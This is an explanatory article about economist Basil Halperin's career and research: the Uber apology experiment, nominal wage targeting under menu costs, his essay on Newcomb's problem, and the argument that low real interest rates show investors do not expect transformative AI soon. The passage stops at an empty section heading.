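# Basil Halperin's career and research on monetary policy and AI

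## From Chicago and Uber to MIT, Stanford and Virginia

Basil Halperin is a macroeconomist at the University of Virginia who studies monetary policy and the economics of artificial intelligence. His best-known argument, developed with Trevor Chow and J. Zachary Mazlish, is that long-term interest rates would be much higher if investors expected AI to transform the economy soon. By this argument, bond investors disagree with people in San Francisco who, as Halperin told David Beckworth (2026) in *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, are moving tens of billions of dollars because they believe something like another Industrial Revolution is close.

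Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Halperin and his co-authors attach a rough number to it: GDP growth of about 30% a year, or ten times the usual pace. At that rate an economy doubles in under three years, compared with about 35 years at 2% growth. The economist Seth Benzell first responded to their argument with "This is so dumb", but came round to it partly because he noticed how demanding this definition is. In *Basil Halperin*, an interview on his and Fradkin's podcast *Justified Posteriors*, Benzell recalls Halperin's reply that AI could automate 60% of jobs, and be a very big deal, without being transformative in this sense.

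The real interest rate is the return on a safe loan after subtracting inflation. If a government bond pays 5% while prices rise 3%, the lender's purchasing power grows by about 2%. The rate can also be negative. Halperin gives the example of autumn 2021, when someone who lent the US government $100 would get back about $99 in inflation-adjusted money a year later. On March 31, 2026, the 30-year real rate was 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years but still within its historical range.

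### Chicago, AQR and Uber

Halperin came to economics through blogs. He had long read Beckworth's, among others, and the two began corresponding after he commented on a post. His first economics class at the University of Chicago was introductory microeconomics with John List, who is known for field experiments. Halperin graduated in 2015 with a degree in mathematics, economics and Chinese, according to his academic job-market CV, *Basil Halperin* (MIT Department of Economics, 2023).

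He then spent 2015 and 2016 as a research analyst at AQR Capital Management, an investment firm, and 2017 and 2018 as a data scientist at Uber, where List was chief economist. List's group, called Ubernomics, had about five people and worked as a sort of internal consultancy. For one month, Halperin was more or less a software engineer. At Uber he could run experiments on a million riders at a time, which macroeconomists almost never get to do. He has joked that he would love to run similar experiments on interest rates if a central bank would let him randomize them.

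### The apology experiment

The main published result from Halperin's time at Uber concerns late rides. Uber shows riders an estimated time of arrival before they request a trip, and some trips arrive much later than estimated. The team matched riders who had very late trips with similar riders who arrived on time, and found that the late group later spent 5–10% less on the platform. In *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies*, Halperin, Ho and colleagues (2019) tested whether an apology could recover some of that lost spending.

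They started from a model by one of the co-authors, Benjamin Ho. In it a customer cannot tell whether a bad ride came from an untrustworthy firm or from bad luck such as traffic. An apology may shift the customer's belief, and the firm apologises if

π · [F(b(y,1)) − F(b(y,0))] > κ

Here y is the quality of the ride, and b is the customer's belief that the firm is trustworthy, with an apology (1) or without one (0). F(b) is the chance that a customer with that belief stays, π is the profit from a customer who stays, and κ is the cost of apologising. The firm apologises when the extra custom is worth more than the apology costs. If apologies are free, every firm makes them, even bad ones, and the customer learns nothing. A costly apology can be informative because a good firm gains more from keeping a customer than a bad firm does, since a bad firm's customers will eventually find it out and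 leave anyway.

The experiment ran for several months of 2017 in six of Uber's largest markets and included 1.5 million riders. Riders entered it after a trip that ranked among the latest 5% for their city, which usually meant 10 to 15 minutes over the estimate. An hour later, they received one of seven emails or no email. The emails differed in whether they included a $5 coupon and in what they said about the delay. In the "basic" apology, Uber expressed regret that the trip had taken too long. In the "status" apology, it admitted that its estimate was at fault, and in the "commitment" apology, it added that it was working hard on arrival times riders could count on. One email offered the coupon with no apology. The team then tracked each rider's spending for 84 days, subtracting any discounts used.

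The table gives the estimated change in spending relative to riders who received nothing. An asterisk marks the estimates that the paper reports as statistically significant.

| Email | After 7 days | After 84 days |
|---|---|---|
| Coupon only | +1.5%* | +0.8% |
| Basic apology and coupon | +1.5%* | +0.9% |
| Status apology and coupon | +1.3%* | +1.1%* |
| Commitment apology and coupon | +0.8% | −0.6% |
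| Basic apology only | +0.7% | −0.9% |
| Status apology only | +0.6% | −0.6% |
| Commitment apology only | −0.2% | −1.4% |

The coupon raised spending, and adding an apology to it made little or no difference. Taken together, the apologies without a coupon had no clear effect on spending after one week but significantly reduced it after twelve. All of these effects are small, though, and the raw averages show less benefit from the coupon than the table does. In the week after the late trip, riders who received nothing spent $45.42, riders who got only a coupon spent $45.74, and riders who got only an apology spent $45.75. The coupon comes out ahead once the regression adjusts for each rider's history, the city and the time of the trip. There was good reason to adjust, since technical limits at Uber had spread newly registered customers unevenly across the groups. But the finding relies on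 that adjustment, and by day 84 only one of the four coupon groups still showed a significant gain in spending.

Uber was also sending $5 coupons at random times in the same cities, but those lowered net spending by 8.3% over a week. The comparison is rough because riders could use the random coupon several times during the week it was valid, and every use counts against net spending. Better evidence that timing matters comes from a separate experiment at the ride-sharing company Via, where a $5 coupon raised spending after a bad ride but had no significant effect when sent at random.

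Repeated apologies could backfire. When riders had a second late trip in the following weeks, the team sent half of them a second apology, and it did the same for those who had a third. The second apology with a coupon made no significant difference. The third reduced spending and the number of rides taken, compared with riders who also had three late trips but received only two apologies. Halperin and his co-authors explain this by treating an apology as a promise. The first apology persuades the customer that the delay was a fluke, so the customer expects better and the next late ride counts more against the firm.

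The design fits that reading fairly well, since the team ran the repeat test within the commitment group, whose email came close to an explicit promise. But a third apology without a coupon had no significant effect, which fits less well because the promise in it was just as broken. Customers opened only about 30% of the emails, so perhaps few noticed an apology without a coupon.

List, Halperin and their co-author Ian Muir did the research while working for Uber, under a contract that gave no party the right to review the manuscript in advance. Halperin, Ho and colleagues (2022) published the final version in *The Economic Journal*.

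### MIT and the turn to AI

Halperin moved to MIT, where he held a fellowship from 2018 and finished his doctorate in 2024. George-Marios Angeletos, Iván Werning and Christian Wolf were on the committee for his dissertation, "Essays in Monetary Economics". In its lead paper, he and Daniele Caratelli study what central banks should do when firms must pay a fixed cost each time they change a price. He also received a grant from Emergent Ventures in 2021, a fellowship from the Global Priorities Institute in 2022 and, in 2023, a first prize in the AI Worldviews Contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

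That last prize is unusual for a monetary economist, but Halperin's interest in AI goes back to high school, when he read Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, a popular forecast of machines overtaking human intelligence. He told Benzell and Fradkin he thought then that he had a few decades to work on other things before any of it became relevant. In the summer of 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model far more fluent than its predecessors, and Halperin "freaked out a little bit for a week or two".

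The idea about interest rates followed in the autumn of 2021, when long-term real rates were at record lows around the world. Halperin's friends in San Francisco were telling him that AI would soon bring either enormous wealth or human extinction. In either case, people would have little reason to save. Investors who believed this should have been demanding high rates, but they were not.

This way of thinking comes partly from AQR. Two of Eugene Fama's doctoral students had founded the firm, and Fama is the Chicago economist most closely associated with the efficient market hypothesis, the claim that market prices already reflect the available information. As Halperin describes it, AQR took Fama's ideas and the rest of the academic literature on asset pricing seriously and tried to earn money from them. He arrived knowing no finance, and says that some of what he learned there went into his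 later research. He does not say exactly which part, but his approach clearly resembles asset pricing, which treats a price as the product of investors' expectations, so an economist can work backward from the price to the expectations.

Other people trying to predict when advanced AI would arrive had surveyed machine-learning engineers or estimated when computers would match the processing power of the human brain. Halperin wanted a forecast from people who would lose money if they were wrong, so he used the bond market. A betting market would have been the obvious source, but he has found no good one with a long horizon, on either advanced AI or GDP growth. He still searches periodically and calls the gap "infuriating".

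Since then he has deliberately shifted his research time toward AI. When Benzell asked whether he had changed his investments because of AI, Halperin answered that his most important asset was his human capital, and that he had "reallocated that heavily" away from monetary policy, which he had been "obsessed with for years and years". Part of the attraction is that so few economists work on AI. Those who start can translate insights that other disciplines already have.

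His shift toward AI was slower than the remark suggests. Three of the four research papers on his 2023 MIT Department of Economics CV are about money and central banking. When he spoke to Beckworth in March 2026, he was still working in that area and preparing a paper on monetary policy during an AI-driven boom.

### Stanford, Stripe and Virginia

After MIT, Halperin spent a year as a postdoctoral researcher at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. He also held a fellowship there on AI's effects on the workforce and the economics of longer lives, advised by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, according to the Stanford Center on Longevity's *Basil Halperin*. By then the lab was trying to make transformative AI a regular topic for economists. Its *ETAI White Paper* (2024), which grew out of a workshop at Asilomar that March, sets out research questions for the field and thanks Halperin and Philip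 Trammell for research assistance.

In 2025 Halperin began to recruit economists more directly to work on AI, through the Stripe Economics of AI Fellowship, which he leads with the payments company. Few economists were working on the subject, and Stripe offered graduate students and early-career researchers initial funding of at least $10,000 each. Applicants needed no background in AI and no project proposal. Graduate students could ask for more money to buy themselves out of a term of teaching. Fellows would also attend a conference in San Francisco and might get access to data from Stripe and its customers. The fellowship gave preference to fast-moving, forward-looking research on transformative AI that would have lasting importance.

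Stripe had planned for 15 to 20 fellows. Halperin later spoke of "24-25 fellows", most likely meaning the number of people. The majority were graduate students. About six months in, he said that the programme had not yet led to any paper that would not have been written otherwise. Fellows such as Parker Whitfill, who studies whether computing power can replace researchers' labour in AI development, were publishing work they had begun on their own. Halperin thinks much of the programme's value comes from the community it builds, and some fellows had decided to write papers together.

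He joined the University of Virginia as an assistant professor in the autumn of 2025. His colleague Anton Korinek had launched the university's Economics of Transformative AI Initiative that August, as Sablik (2025) reports in *Anton Korinek*, an interview for the Richmond Fed's magazine. Korinek had made a similar move to Halperin's, but earlier, turning from financial crises to AI over the previous decade. The two have since written with Tom Davidson and Thomas Holden about whether automating research could set off explosive growth.

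Another Virginia economist, Lee Lockwood, works with Korinek on public finance. Project Liberty's *Stanford Digital Economy Lab Releases "The Digitalist Papers, Volume 2"* describes their contribution to that collection as a study of how governments could pay for a response to transformative AI. Labour now generates about two-thirds of income and probably a larger share of tax revenue, so if the value of work collapsed, governments would lose much of their revenue just as displaced workers needed help.

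By July 2026, Korinek had gone on leave from Virginia to head Transformative AI Economic Studies at the AI company Anthropic, according to UVA Darden (2026), the university's business school. Halperin has stayed in academia, which he attributes to stubbornness and a preference for not having a boss, though he thinks highly of the economics being done at the AI companies. At Virginia he researches AI and teaches macroeconomics, and Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Basil Halperin* also lists him as a Digital Fellow.

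## Monetary policy research and the blog

Before he worked on AI, Halperin mainly studied what a central bank should do when prices are slow to change. Firms often keep their prices the same for months, even when their costs change. A central bank cannot set those prices, but it can raise or lower the general level of wages and prices by loosening or tightening monetary policy, and it has to choose what path that level should follow.

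Over the past three decades, many central banks have chosen to keep inflation stable. The theory behind that choice relies heavily on Calvo pricing, a modelling assumption that firms can change prices only at random moments. Halperin finds this assumption mathematically beautiful but unsatisfying, because it doesn't explain why prices are slow to change. *Optimal Monetary Policy Under Menu Costs* (Caratelli and Halperin, 2025) replaces it with menu costs, so a firm can change its price at any time but pays a fixed cost for each change.

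The term "menu costs" comes from restaurants, which had to print new menus when they changed prices. Halperin gave Beckworth other examples, such as Walmart paying staff to replace price tags, or a small business owner spending time deciding what to charge. Economists who have measured these costs directly put them at 0.6% to 1.2% of a firm's annual revenue.

### A town with 100 firms

Halperin explains the paper's main result with a town of 100 firms, one of which becomes more productive. That firm's costs fall, so its price should fall relative to everyone else's. If the town's central bank keeps the price level stable, the other 99 firms must raise their prices to offset the one cut, and all 100 pay the menu cost. If the bank lets the price level fall, only the more productive firm has to change its price, and relative prices still end up where they should be.

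The equations of the paper's baseline model give a sense of the sizes involved. Suppose each firm is a sector of its own, and the lucky one becomes 10% more productive:

| | Stable price level | Stable nominal wages |
|---|---|---|
| Price at the more productive firm | −9.0% | −9.1% |
| Price at each of the other 99 firms | +0.1% | 0 |
| Average price level | 0 | −0.1% |
| Output | +0.1% | +0.1% |
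| Nominal wages | +0.1% | 0 |
| Firms paying the menu cost | 100 | 1 |

Output rises equally in both cases. The only difference is how much work goes into changing prices.

Nominal wages, meaning wages in money terms, matter because a firm's cost per unit is the nominal wage divided by its productivity. If nominal wages stay constant, so do costs at the 99 firms whose productivity has not changed, and those firms have no reason to change their prices. Wages in this model are perfectly flexible, so the case for stabilising them does not depend on their being hard to change.

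The link to total spending comes from two conditions that hold in the baseline model:

P · C = M  and  W = M

P is the price level, C is consumption (which here equals output), M is the money supply and W is the nominal wage. P · C is therefore nominal GDP, which always equals the nominal wage, so a central bank that keeps one steady also keeps the other steady. If P · C is constant, a rise in output must come with a matching fall in prices. The model therefore leads to nominal GDP targeting, a policy of keeping total spending in money terms on a steady path. When a bad shock reduces output, the central bank should let prices rise.

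In this example, a firm that has to pay to change its price would probably not do so for 0.1%, and Halperin says that firms ignore small shocks. But if the 99 firms did nothing, the price level would fall slightly and the bank would miss its target. The waste is easier to picture in an economy with a few large sectors, where a big shock to one requires noticeable price changes in the rest.

The result also depends on the shock hitting some firms and not others. If every firm became 10% more productive at once, relative prices would not need to change. The central bank could let wages rise by 10%, which would keep unit costs constant, so no firm would have to change its price. Zero inflation would then be the best policy even with menu costs. Caratelli and Halperin find that exact nominal wage targeting is optimal only under their simplest assumptions about production. When they add supply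 chains or other differences between sectors, prices and output should still move in opposite directions, but not necessarily one for one.

### Why Calvo pricing leads to different advice

With Calvo pricing, the best response to the same shock is to keep inflation stable. When the more productive sector wants to cut its prices, only some of its firms can. Firms with identical costs then charge different prices, so customers buy too much from some and too little from others. Doubling the price gap roughly quadruples the harm, so the central bank should loosen monetary policy a little. Firms in the productive sector then want a smaller price cut. This creates small price gaps in the other sectors, but many small gaps do less harm than one large one.

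A menu cost, by contrast, is the same whether the price change is large or small, so spreading the adjustment across sectors only makes more firms pay it.

Halperin acknowledges that economists still disagree about which assumption is closer to the truth, but he thinks the most important evidence favours menu costs. The economist Alberto Cavallo has collected a huge number of prices from retailers' websites, and the pattern of changes fits a model in which firms avoid small adjustments. Firms also changed prices more often during the COVID pandemic, when shocks were unusually large, whereas under Calvo pricing the size of a shock should not affect how often prices change.

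The best argument Halperin can offer for Calvo pricing is that gathering information is also costly. A firm that checks its competitors' prices only every six months will change its own on that schedule, whatever happens in between. He also grants that the two kinds of model often describe the economy's behavior in very similar ways. But he argues that they differ on which policy is best, because that depends on second-order effects that the usual approximations leave out.

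### How much would the policy help?

In the 2023 version of *Optimal monetary policy under menu costs*, which Halperin took to the academic job market, Caratelli and Halperin reported that targeting nominal wages instead of inflation cut the welfare loss from menu costs by 81%. The main figure in the abstract of the June 2025 version is instead a welfare gain of 0.32%, equivalent to a 0.32% increase in household consumption, or about $3 for every $1,000 spent.

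These figures measure different things, so the smaller one doesn't necessarily scale back the claim. The 81% is a share of the losses from menu costs alone, and removing most of a small loss can easily amount to a fraction of a percent of consumption. But the 0.32% is a better measure of how much the choice of policy matters.

The estimated gain comes from a richer simulation than the town example. Firms face their own shocks as well as shocks to their whole sector, and they occasionally get to change a price for free, which adds an element of Calvo pricing. Caratelli and Halperin chose the menu costs to match direct measurements, and the sectoral shocks to match US output from 1984 to 2019. Part of the gain comes from firms spending less on unnecessary price changes. The comparison is with a central bank that stabilises inflation, but real central banks often tolerate some extra inflation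 after a supply shock, so the gain over current policy could well be smaller.

### Oil shocks and "eclectically optimal" policy

Halperin thinks energy is a special case, even though a jump in the price of oil is a shock to one relative price. Energy prices change all the time, so there is little menu cost to save on. He prefers the economist Aoki's argument that if one good has a flexible price and all other prices are sticky, the central bank can ignore the flexible one. That is a reason to watch core inflation, which excludes energy. The bank would look through the oil shock under either argument, but under Aoki's it would still target a measure of inflation.

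George Selgin's short book *Less Than Zero* (1997) argues that prices should fall as productivity rises. It includes a case, made without mathematics, for nominal income targeting under menu costs, which Halperin says takes up about two pages. Halperin and Caratelli work out exactly what the best policy is and estimate the loss from inflation targeting. Halperin told Beckworth, whose doctoral adviser was Selgin, that the book is among the most conceptually important works on monetary economics of the last 30 or 40 years, because Selgin anticipated several results that others proved formally decades later.

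Some of those results concern other reasons why money affects the real economy. In some models where people have borrowed in fixed money terms, the best policy is to keep nominal GDP on a steady path. When firms and households have incomplete information about the economy, prices should again fall as output rises. Research on sticky wages supports keeping nominal wages stable. Sticky prices used to be the exception, because economists usually modelled them with Calvo pricing. Modelling them with menu costs instead gives a similar result to the others, which is why Halperin calls nominal GDP targeting, "or something like it", "eclectically optimal".

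The phrase is both an endorsement and a hedge. Each of these problems calls for a slightly different policy, which Halperin says does not fully satisfy him as a theorist. Nobody has compared the problems directly to find out which matters most, and he does not know how one would. The agreement is that inflation should fall when output rises, while support for holding nominal GDP itself constant is narrower.

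Scott Sumner (2026), in *Basil Halperin on eclectically optimal policy*, sees this as a strength. Sumner, an economist and blogger who has long advocated nominal GDP targeting, compares Halperin to Bennett McCallum, who proposed such a target around 1980. Sumner thinks both want a policy that works reasonably well under many assumptions, since economists do not know which are right.

### The blog

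After the 2008 financial crisis, Sumner and Beckworth were among the economics bloggers who debated why the recovery was so slow. Halperin continues their arguments in his own essays. He started a newsletter in November 2020 to announce new essays, and it also covers school and teenage suicide, the slowdown in economic growth and, from 2023, AI and interest rates.

The essay closest to his research, from June 2021, argues that macroeconomists made a mistake when they switched from sticky-wage to sticky-price models. Sumner, in *Basil Halperin on sticky wage models*, called it excellent and quoted its policy conclusion, that a central bank facing sticky wages should stabilise nominal wages. So Halperin had already arrived at nominal wage targeting for a different reason. The menu-cost paper's argument is stronger in one respect, because it supports the same policy even if wages are flexible.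 Tyler Cowen was more cautious about the essay, writing in Marginal Revolution's *Basil Halperin on sticky wage vs. sticky price models* (2021) that its case depends on the wages of new hires, for which there had been no real evidence until 2020.

Halperin's October 2021 essay "Recessions are always and everywhere caused by monetary policy" defends the claim in its title, although he later wrote that it was really about what causality is. In April 2022 the prediction site Metaculus published his essay on its forecasts, *Monetary Policy in 2050*. On a Metaculus question opened that month, a group of 25 forecasters gave a 48% probability that the Federal Reserve would adopt his preferred policy, nominal GDP or wage targeting, by 2050.

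### Newcomb's problem as a central bank's problem

In March 2022 Halperin applied an idea from central banking to a philosophical puzzle. In the puzzle, a machine scans your brain and predicts, very accurately, whether you will take a mystery box alone or together with a box that visibly contains $100. The mystery box contains $1 million if the machine predicted that you would take it alone, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. The contents are fixed before you choose.

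| Your choice | Machine predicted one box | Machine predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take both boxes | $1,000,100 | $100 |
| Take only the mystery box | $1,000,000 | $0 |

Whichever column you are in, taking both boxes earns $100 more. Yet people who take one box almost always leave with $1 million, and people who take both almost always leave with $100. Philosophers have argued about this for decades, and some have proposed new theories of rational choice under which taking one box is correct.

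In *Newcomb's problem is just a standard time consistency problem*, Halperin (2022) argues that Newcomb's problem mixes up two moments. Once the boxes are in front of you, you can't change what is in them, so you should take both. Before the machine scans you, you should commit to taking one, if you can, because the machine will detect the commitment and the million will be there. Economists call this a time consistency problem because the best plan to commit to in advance differs from the best action when the moment comes. Halperin's everyday example is wanting your future self to eat only half a cookie.

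Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in 1977 that central banks can face the same problem. A central bank wants the public to expect low inflation. Once people have set wages and prices on that basis, the bank can boost employment for a while by creating more inflation than they expected. But the public knows the bank is tempted to do this, so it expects high inflation from the start. The bank then ends up with high inflation and no boost to employment, which is worse than if it had bound itself to low inflation in advance.

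In the comparison, the bank is the person choosing and the public is the machine. Creating inflation corresponds to taking both boxes, and the bank ranks its four possible outcomes in the same order as the four sums in the table. Halperin credits the match to Frydman, O'Driscoll and Schotter (1982) and to a clearer statement by Broome (1989). Weber (2016) also connected Newcomb's problem with commitment, treating the predictor as a player in a game, as Halperin thinks philosophers should. Since economists can already solve the central bank's problem with textbook methods, Halperin concludes that Newcomb's problem requires no new decision theory. He rates his confidence as "medium".

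The match is looser than the tables suggest. The public predicts the bank's behaviour from incentives that any bank in that position would have, whereas Newcomb's machine reads an individual brain. Halperin assumes that anyone who has not committed will take both boxes, so his argument leaves out the person who would take one box without committing and would still find the million there.

Philosophers disagree about that assumption. Causal decision theorists count only what a choice brings about, so they take both boxes. Evidential decision theorists also count what the choice indicates. If the machine is right 99% of the time, someone who takes one box gets $990,000 on average, and someone who takes both gets $10,100. Both camps maximise expected utility, but they use different probabilities. Halperin's "standard" answer for the moment of choice is the causal one, and he writes that he cannot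 work out what the distinction means in contexts he cares about.

Some philosophers reject a sharp separation between the two moments. Hoefer, Viger and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, compare a decision to a golf swing, which needs a follow-through after the ball has gone. They argue that a rational person's intentions cohere over time, and that this links the choice to the earlier prediction closely enough to justify taking one box. The philosopher Schwarz is closer to Halperin. Schwarz holds that a rational agent might bind itself in advance and so take one box, but that it would then be carrying out a plan rather than making a decision.

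The strongest objection to Halperin's conclusion came from a reader of the essay who was thinking about AI. An AI's designer always chooses in advance, so by Halperin's own reasoning the designer should want a system that takes one box. But a program that picks the best available action at each moment, as Halperin advises, will take both. The designer needs a different algorithm that also works in unforeseen situations, and Halperin does not supply one in the essay. Another reader pointed out that "timeless decision theory", one of the proposals Halperin considers unnecessary, already looks like an attempt at such an algorithm.

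Halperin had anticipated part of this. He wrote that the most charitable reading of such work is as a search for a decision theory immune to time consistency problems, and he called that search "totally a fool's errand", while admitting that he had no proof. He also noted that some of the literature assumes commitment. In one approach, players submit computer programs that can read each other's code, which makes cooperation possible, but only because nobody can rewrite a program after submitting it. That is a large assumption for people but may be true of software, though the designer still has to decide what the program should do.

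Halperin would rather work on an agent's environment than on its decision algorithm. He wants rules and incentives that make the best action for society also the best for each agent, human or artificial. This is the usual approach in economics, and it would help where someone can write the rules. An AI that meets a good predictor under rules its designer did not choose would still need a way to decide. Halperin advises human readers to become, now, the type of person who would take one box in Newcomb's problem. As a general policy, this advice is close to the kind of decision theory he says nobody needs.

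## What real interest rates say about AI, with Trevor Chow and J. Zachary Mazlish

Halperin, Trevor Chow and J. Zachary Mazlish began studying interest rates because of debates with friends in San Francisco. On January 10, 2023, they posted *AGI and the EMH* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish 2023), whose initials stand for artificial general intelligence and the efficient market hypothesis, on the EA Forum and LessWrong, two sites where people debate AI risk. They argued that bond investors seemed to expect neither an AI boom nor extinction in the next 30 years. The essay won the Open Philanthropy prize that year.

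Chow was then at Stanford, and Mazlish was at Oxford and the Global Priorities Institute. Beckworth's podcast, Macro Musings (2024), still introduced Mazlish as an Oxford economist in December 2024. The three turned the essay into an academic paper in November 2023, and it became the third chapter of Halperin's doctoral thesis, *Essays in Monetary Policy and Growth* (2024). They have kept revising it, most recently in June 2026. By that August, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) had cited it in a discussion of how AI might affect the natural rate of interest.

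### Why growth and extinction both raise rates

The argument rests on consumption smoothing, which means saving or borrowing so that spending varies less over time than income does. Someone who expects to be far richer next year, or to be dead with nobody to leave money to, has little reason to save this year. If many people think this way, fewer lend, so borrowers have to offer higher interest rates. Halperin compares this to the price of apples rising when the supply shrinks.

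Suppose a household is deciding whether to spend one more dollar now or lend it for a year. Spending it is worth u′(C₀), the extra satisfaction from a dollar at today's level of consumption. Lending it brings back 1 + r dollars, each worth u′(C₁) next year. The household discounts these for impatience, ρ, and for the yearly risk of extinction, δ. At the going interest rate, it should be indifferent between the two:

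u′(C₀) = (1 + r)(1 − δ) · u′(C₁) / (1 + ρ)

Economists usually assume that u′(C) = C^(−γ), so an extra dollar matters less to a richer household. If consumption grows at rate g, next year's dollar is worth (1 + g)^(−γ) times as much as today's. Substituting that in, and ignoring products of small numbers, gives

r ≈ ρ + δ + γg

Here γ is the inverse of the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures how readily people shift spending between today and later when the interest rate changes. If the elasticity is 0.5, γ is 2, and each extra point of growth adds two points to the interest rate. Extinction risk raises the rate in the same way impatience does, so a 2% yearly risk adds about two points.

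Companies' borrowing pushes rates the same way. If they expect high returns from AI, they borrow more to build data centers. Halperin mentioned a Meta bond issue of about $27 billion to Beckworth, and he thinks such borrowing is probably already raising rates.

### How high would rates be?

For example, suppose people have log utility (γ = 1) and 1% impatience, there is no extinction risk, and everyone knows that growth will be 2% a year for 20 years and then 30% a year for ten. Consumption would end up about 20 times as high as today, and the 30-year real yield would be about 11.7%. The actual yield in March 2026 was 2.75%.

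Nobody is that certain, so the next table repeats the calculation for investors who think the boom may not happen, in which case growth stays at 2%. The last column replaces the boom with extinction before the bond matures.

| Probability of the event | 30-year yield, boom | 30-year yield, extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% | 3.4% |
| 20% | 3.7% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
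| 90% | 9.1% | 11.2% |
| 100% | 11.7% | nobody lends |

A 20% chance of the boom adds only 0.7 percentage points to the real interest rate. The bond pays the same amount either way, but a dollar is worth about 11 times as much to the bondholder if the boom never comes. The bond's price therefore depends mostly on the future without a boom, even when investors take the boom seriously.

A difference of 0.7 points is also smaller than the uncertainty about what the yield would be without AI. In one benchmark, Chow and his co-authors assume ordinary growth of 1% per person, which makes the ordinary yield 2.0% instead of 3.0%. A yield of 2.75% would then be consistent with investors seeing about a one-in-five chance of the boom. The low yield is good evidence that investors are not close to certain of an early transformation, but much weaker evidence about whether they give it a modest probability.

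The test works better for events that are close. If investors saw a 20% chance of 30% growth starting immediately, the 10-year yield in this illustration would be 5.1%. Halperin, Chow and Mazlish are therefore most confident in rejecting the shortest timelines, of up to ten years. Halperin told Beckworth that markets do not seem to predict such growth "with any strong degree of confidence". He added that even 5% growth, which would be astounding for the United States, would be hard to detect in interest rates.

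### Are the bond investors right?

When Chow and colleagues wrote the essay, yields were lower still. The US 30-year real rate had ended 2022 at 1.6%, after averaging 0.7% over the year. The 10-year rate was also 1.6%, so investors were demanding no extra return to lend for 30 years rather than 10. In autumn 2021 the UK had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4%.

If the efficient market hypothesis holds, these yields are a good forecast, because an investor who knows better can make money by trading, which moves the price toward the right level. Halperin, Chow and Mazlish consider this a reasonable starting assumption, in which case transformative AI is unlikely within 30 to 50 years. But if investors are wrong and AI will arrive sooner, real rates are too low, and anyone who recognizes this can profit by betting that rates will rise. Philanthropists could also borrow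 cheaply and spend the money on AI safety now. They estimate that such a mistake would mean at least $1 trillion in missed profit in the US Treasury market alone.

The bet would have made money, because a 30-year inflation-linked bond that makes a single payment at maturity costs about 29% less at a yield of 2.75% than at 1.6%. But Halperin thinks the rise in rates since the pandemic probably has more to do with central banks fighting inflation than with AI.

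Believers in short timelines also might not correct the price, because nobody can collect on a bet after extinction and the winnings would matter little in a world of abundance. The bet is attractive only if other investors change their minds while money is still useful, which might take years.

In a later working paper on "overreaction and forecast horizon", Halperin and Mazlish (2025) report that longer-term expectations overreact more than shorter-term ones. If bond investors share this tendency, long-term yields are a less reliable forecast than the efficient market hypothesis suggests. But overreaction to AI news should make yields too high, which makes it harder to explain why they stayed low. Overreaction to years of slow growth could instead explain the low yields.

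### Why not use stock prices?

Stock prices are an ambiguous guide to what investors expect from AI, because the two kinds of transformative AI push prices in opposite directions. Shares in AI companies can soar when investors are optimistic, but extinction would make every share worthless. A flat stock market could therefore mean that investors expect little from AI, or that their hopes and fears cancel out.

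Even a boom might not raise the value of the shares that investors can buy. A private company might develop the technology, or a government might nationalize it. Some AI companies might also have promised to give away profits above a certain level.

Higher growth can even lower share prices. It raises future profits, but it also raises the interest rate that investors use to convert those profits into today's money. In the simplest model, where dividends grow at g forever, the price of a share divided by its dividend is

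1 / (r − g) = 1 / (ρ + δ + (γ − 1)g)

Faster growth lowers this ratio if γ is above 1 and raises it if γ is below 1. Economists disagree about the value of γ. Macroeconomists often assume it is above 1, while specialists in asset pricing often assume it is below 1. Real interest rates rise either way, and γ affects only how much.

### Do rates really follow growth?

The data have not always supported the link between growth and real rates. Tyler Cowen's "Third Law" holds that "all propositions about real interest rates are wrong", and Halperin, Chow and Mazlish admit to violating it. They attribute the mixed evidence to poor measurement. Most bonds promise a fixed sum of money, so researchers have to subtract expected inflation to get the real rate, and they usually estimate expected inflation from past inflation. In September 2023 that method would have predicted US inflation of about 3.7%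 for the coming year, while professional forecasters expected 2.7%.

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) instead uses yields on inflation-linked bonds from 14 countries, going back to 1985 for the UK. For a larger sample, it subtracts professional forecasts of inflation over the next ten years from the yields on ordinary government bonds. The forecasts come from a dataset that covers 89 countries. The paper adjusts both measures for default risk and compares them with growth forecasts from the same dataset.

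The table gives the estimated rise in the 10-year real rate, in percentage points, when expected growth is one point higher. Each range covers separate estimates for consumption and GDP.

| Comparison | Inflation-linked bonds | Ordinary bonds minus expected inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | 0.60–0.65 | 0.19 |
| Change since the last survey | 0.50–0.99 | 0.23–0.42 |
| Change over two years | 0.41–0.44 | 0.28–0.33 |
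| Change over five years | 0.40–0.63 | 0.82–0.89 |

Every estimate is positive, and all but one are significant at the 5% level. Halperin, Chow and Mazlish put more trust in the estimates based on changes, which average 0.53. But changes in expected growth explain at most 10% of the variation in changes in real rates.

Applying these estimates to transformative AI also requires a huge extrapolation. To limit noise, Halperin, Chow and Mazlish drop cases where expected GDP growth changed by more than half a percentage point between surveys. The boom in the illustration raises average growth over 30 years by more than eight points. If the estimate of 0.53 still held, the boom would add about 4.5 points to the yield, roughly half of what log utility implies. The yield would still be well above 2.75%.

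Real rates also tend to be higher before periods of faster growth in the US, the UK, Australia and Canada. The evidence is weaker than the number of data points suggests, because the periods overlap and the four economies tend to grow together.

Showing that growth expectations cause the higher rates is harder. In 2023, Halperin, Chow and Mazlish planned to test this with patent announcements, which may change expected growth for reasons unrelated to interest rates, but they had not finished that part. In their December 2024 abstract, reposted in Climateer Investing's *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2025), they claim a causal effect. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025; revised July 2026) describes the results in the newest version of their paper as positive correlations.

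There is almost no direct evidence for extinction, so Chow and his co-authors turn to individuals' risk of death. When a new AIDS therapy lengthened lives in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. In another study, people who learned earlier that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These findings support the idea that people invest less when they expect shorter lives, but they don't show that bond yields respond. The Cold War ought to be a closer parallel, but Chow and his co-authors write in the essay that people who feared nuclear war saved less, and in a passage of the 2023 paper that they saved more.

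### Why rates might stay low anyway

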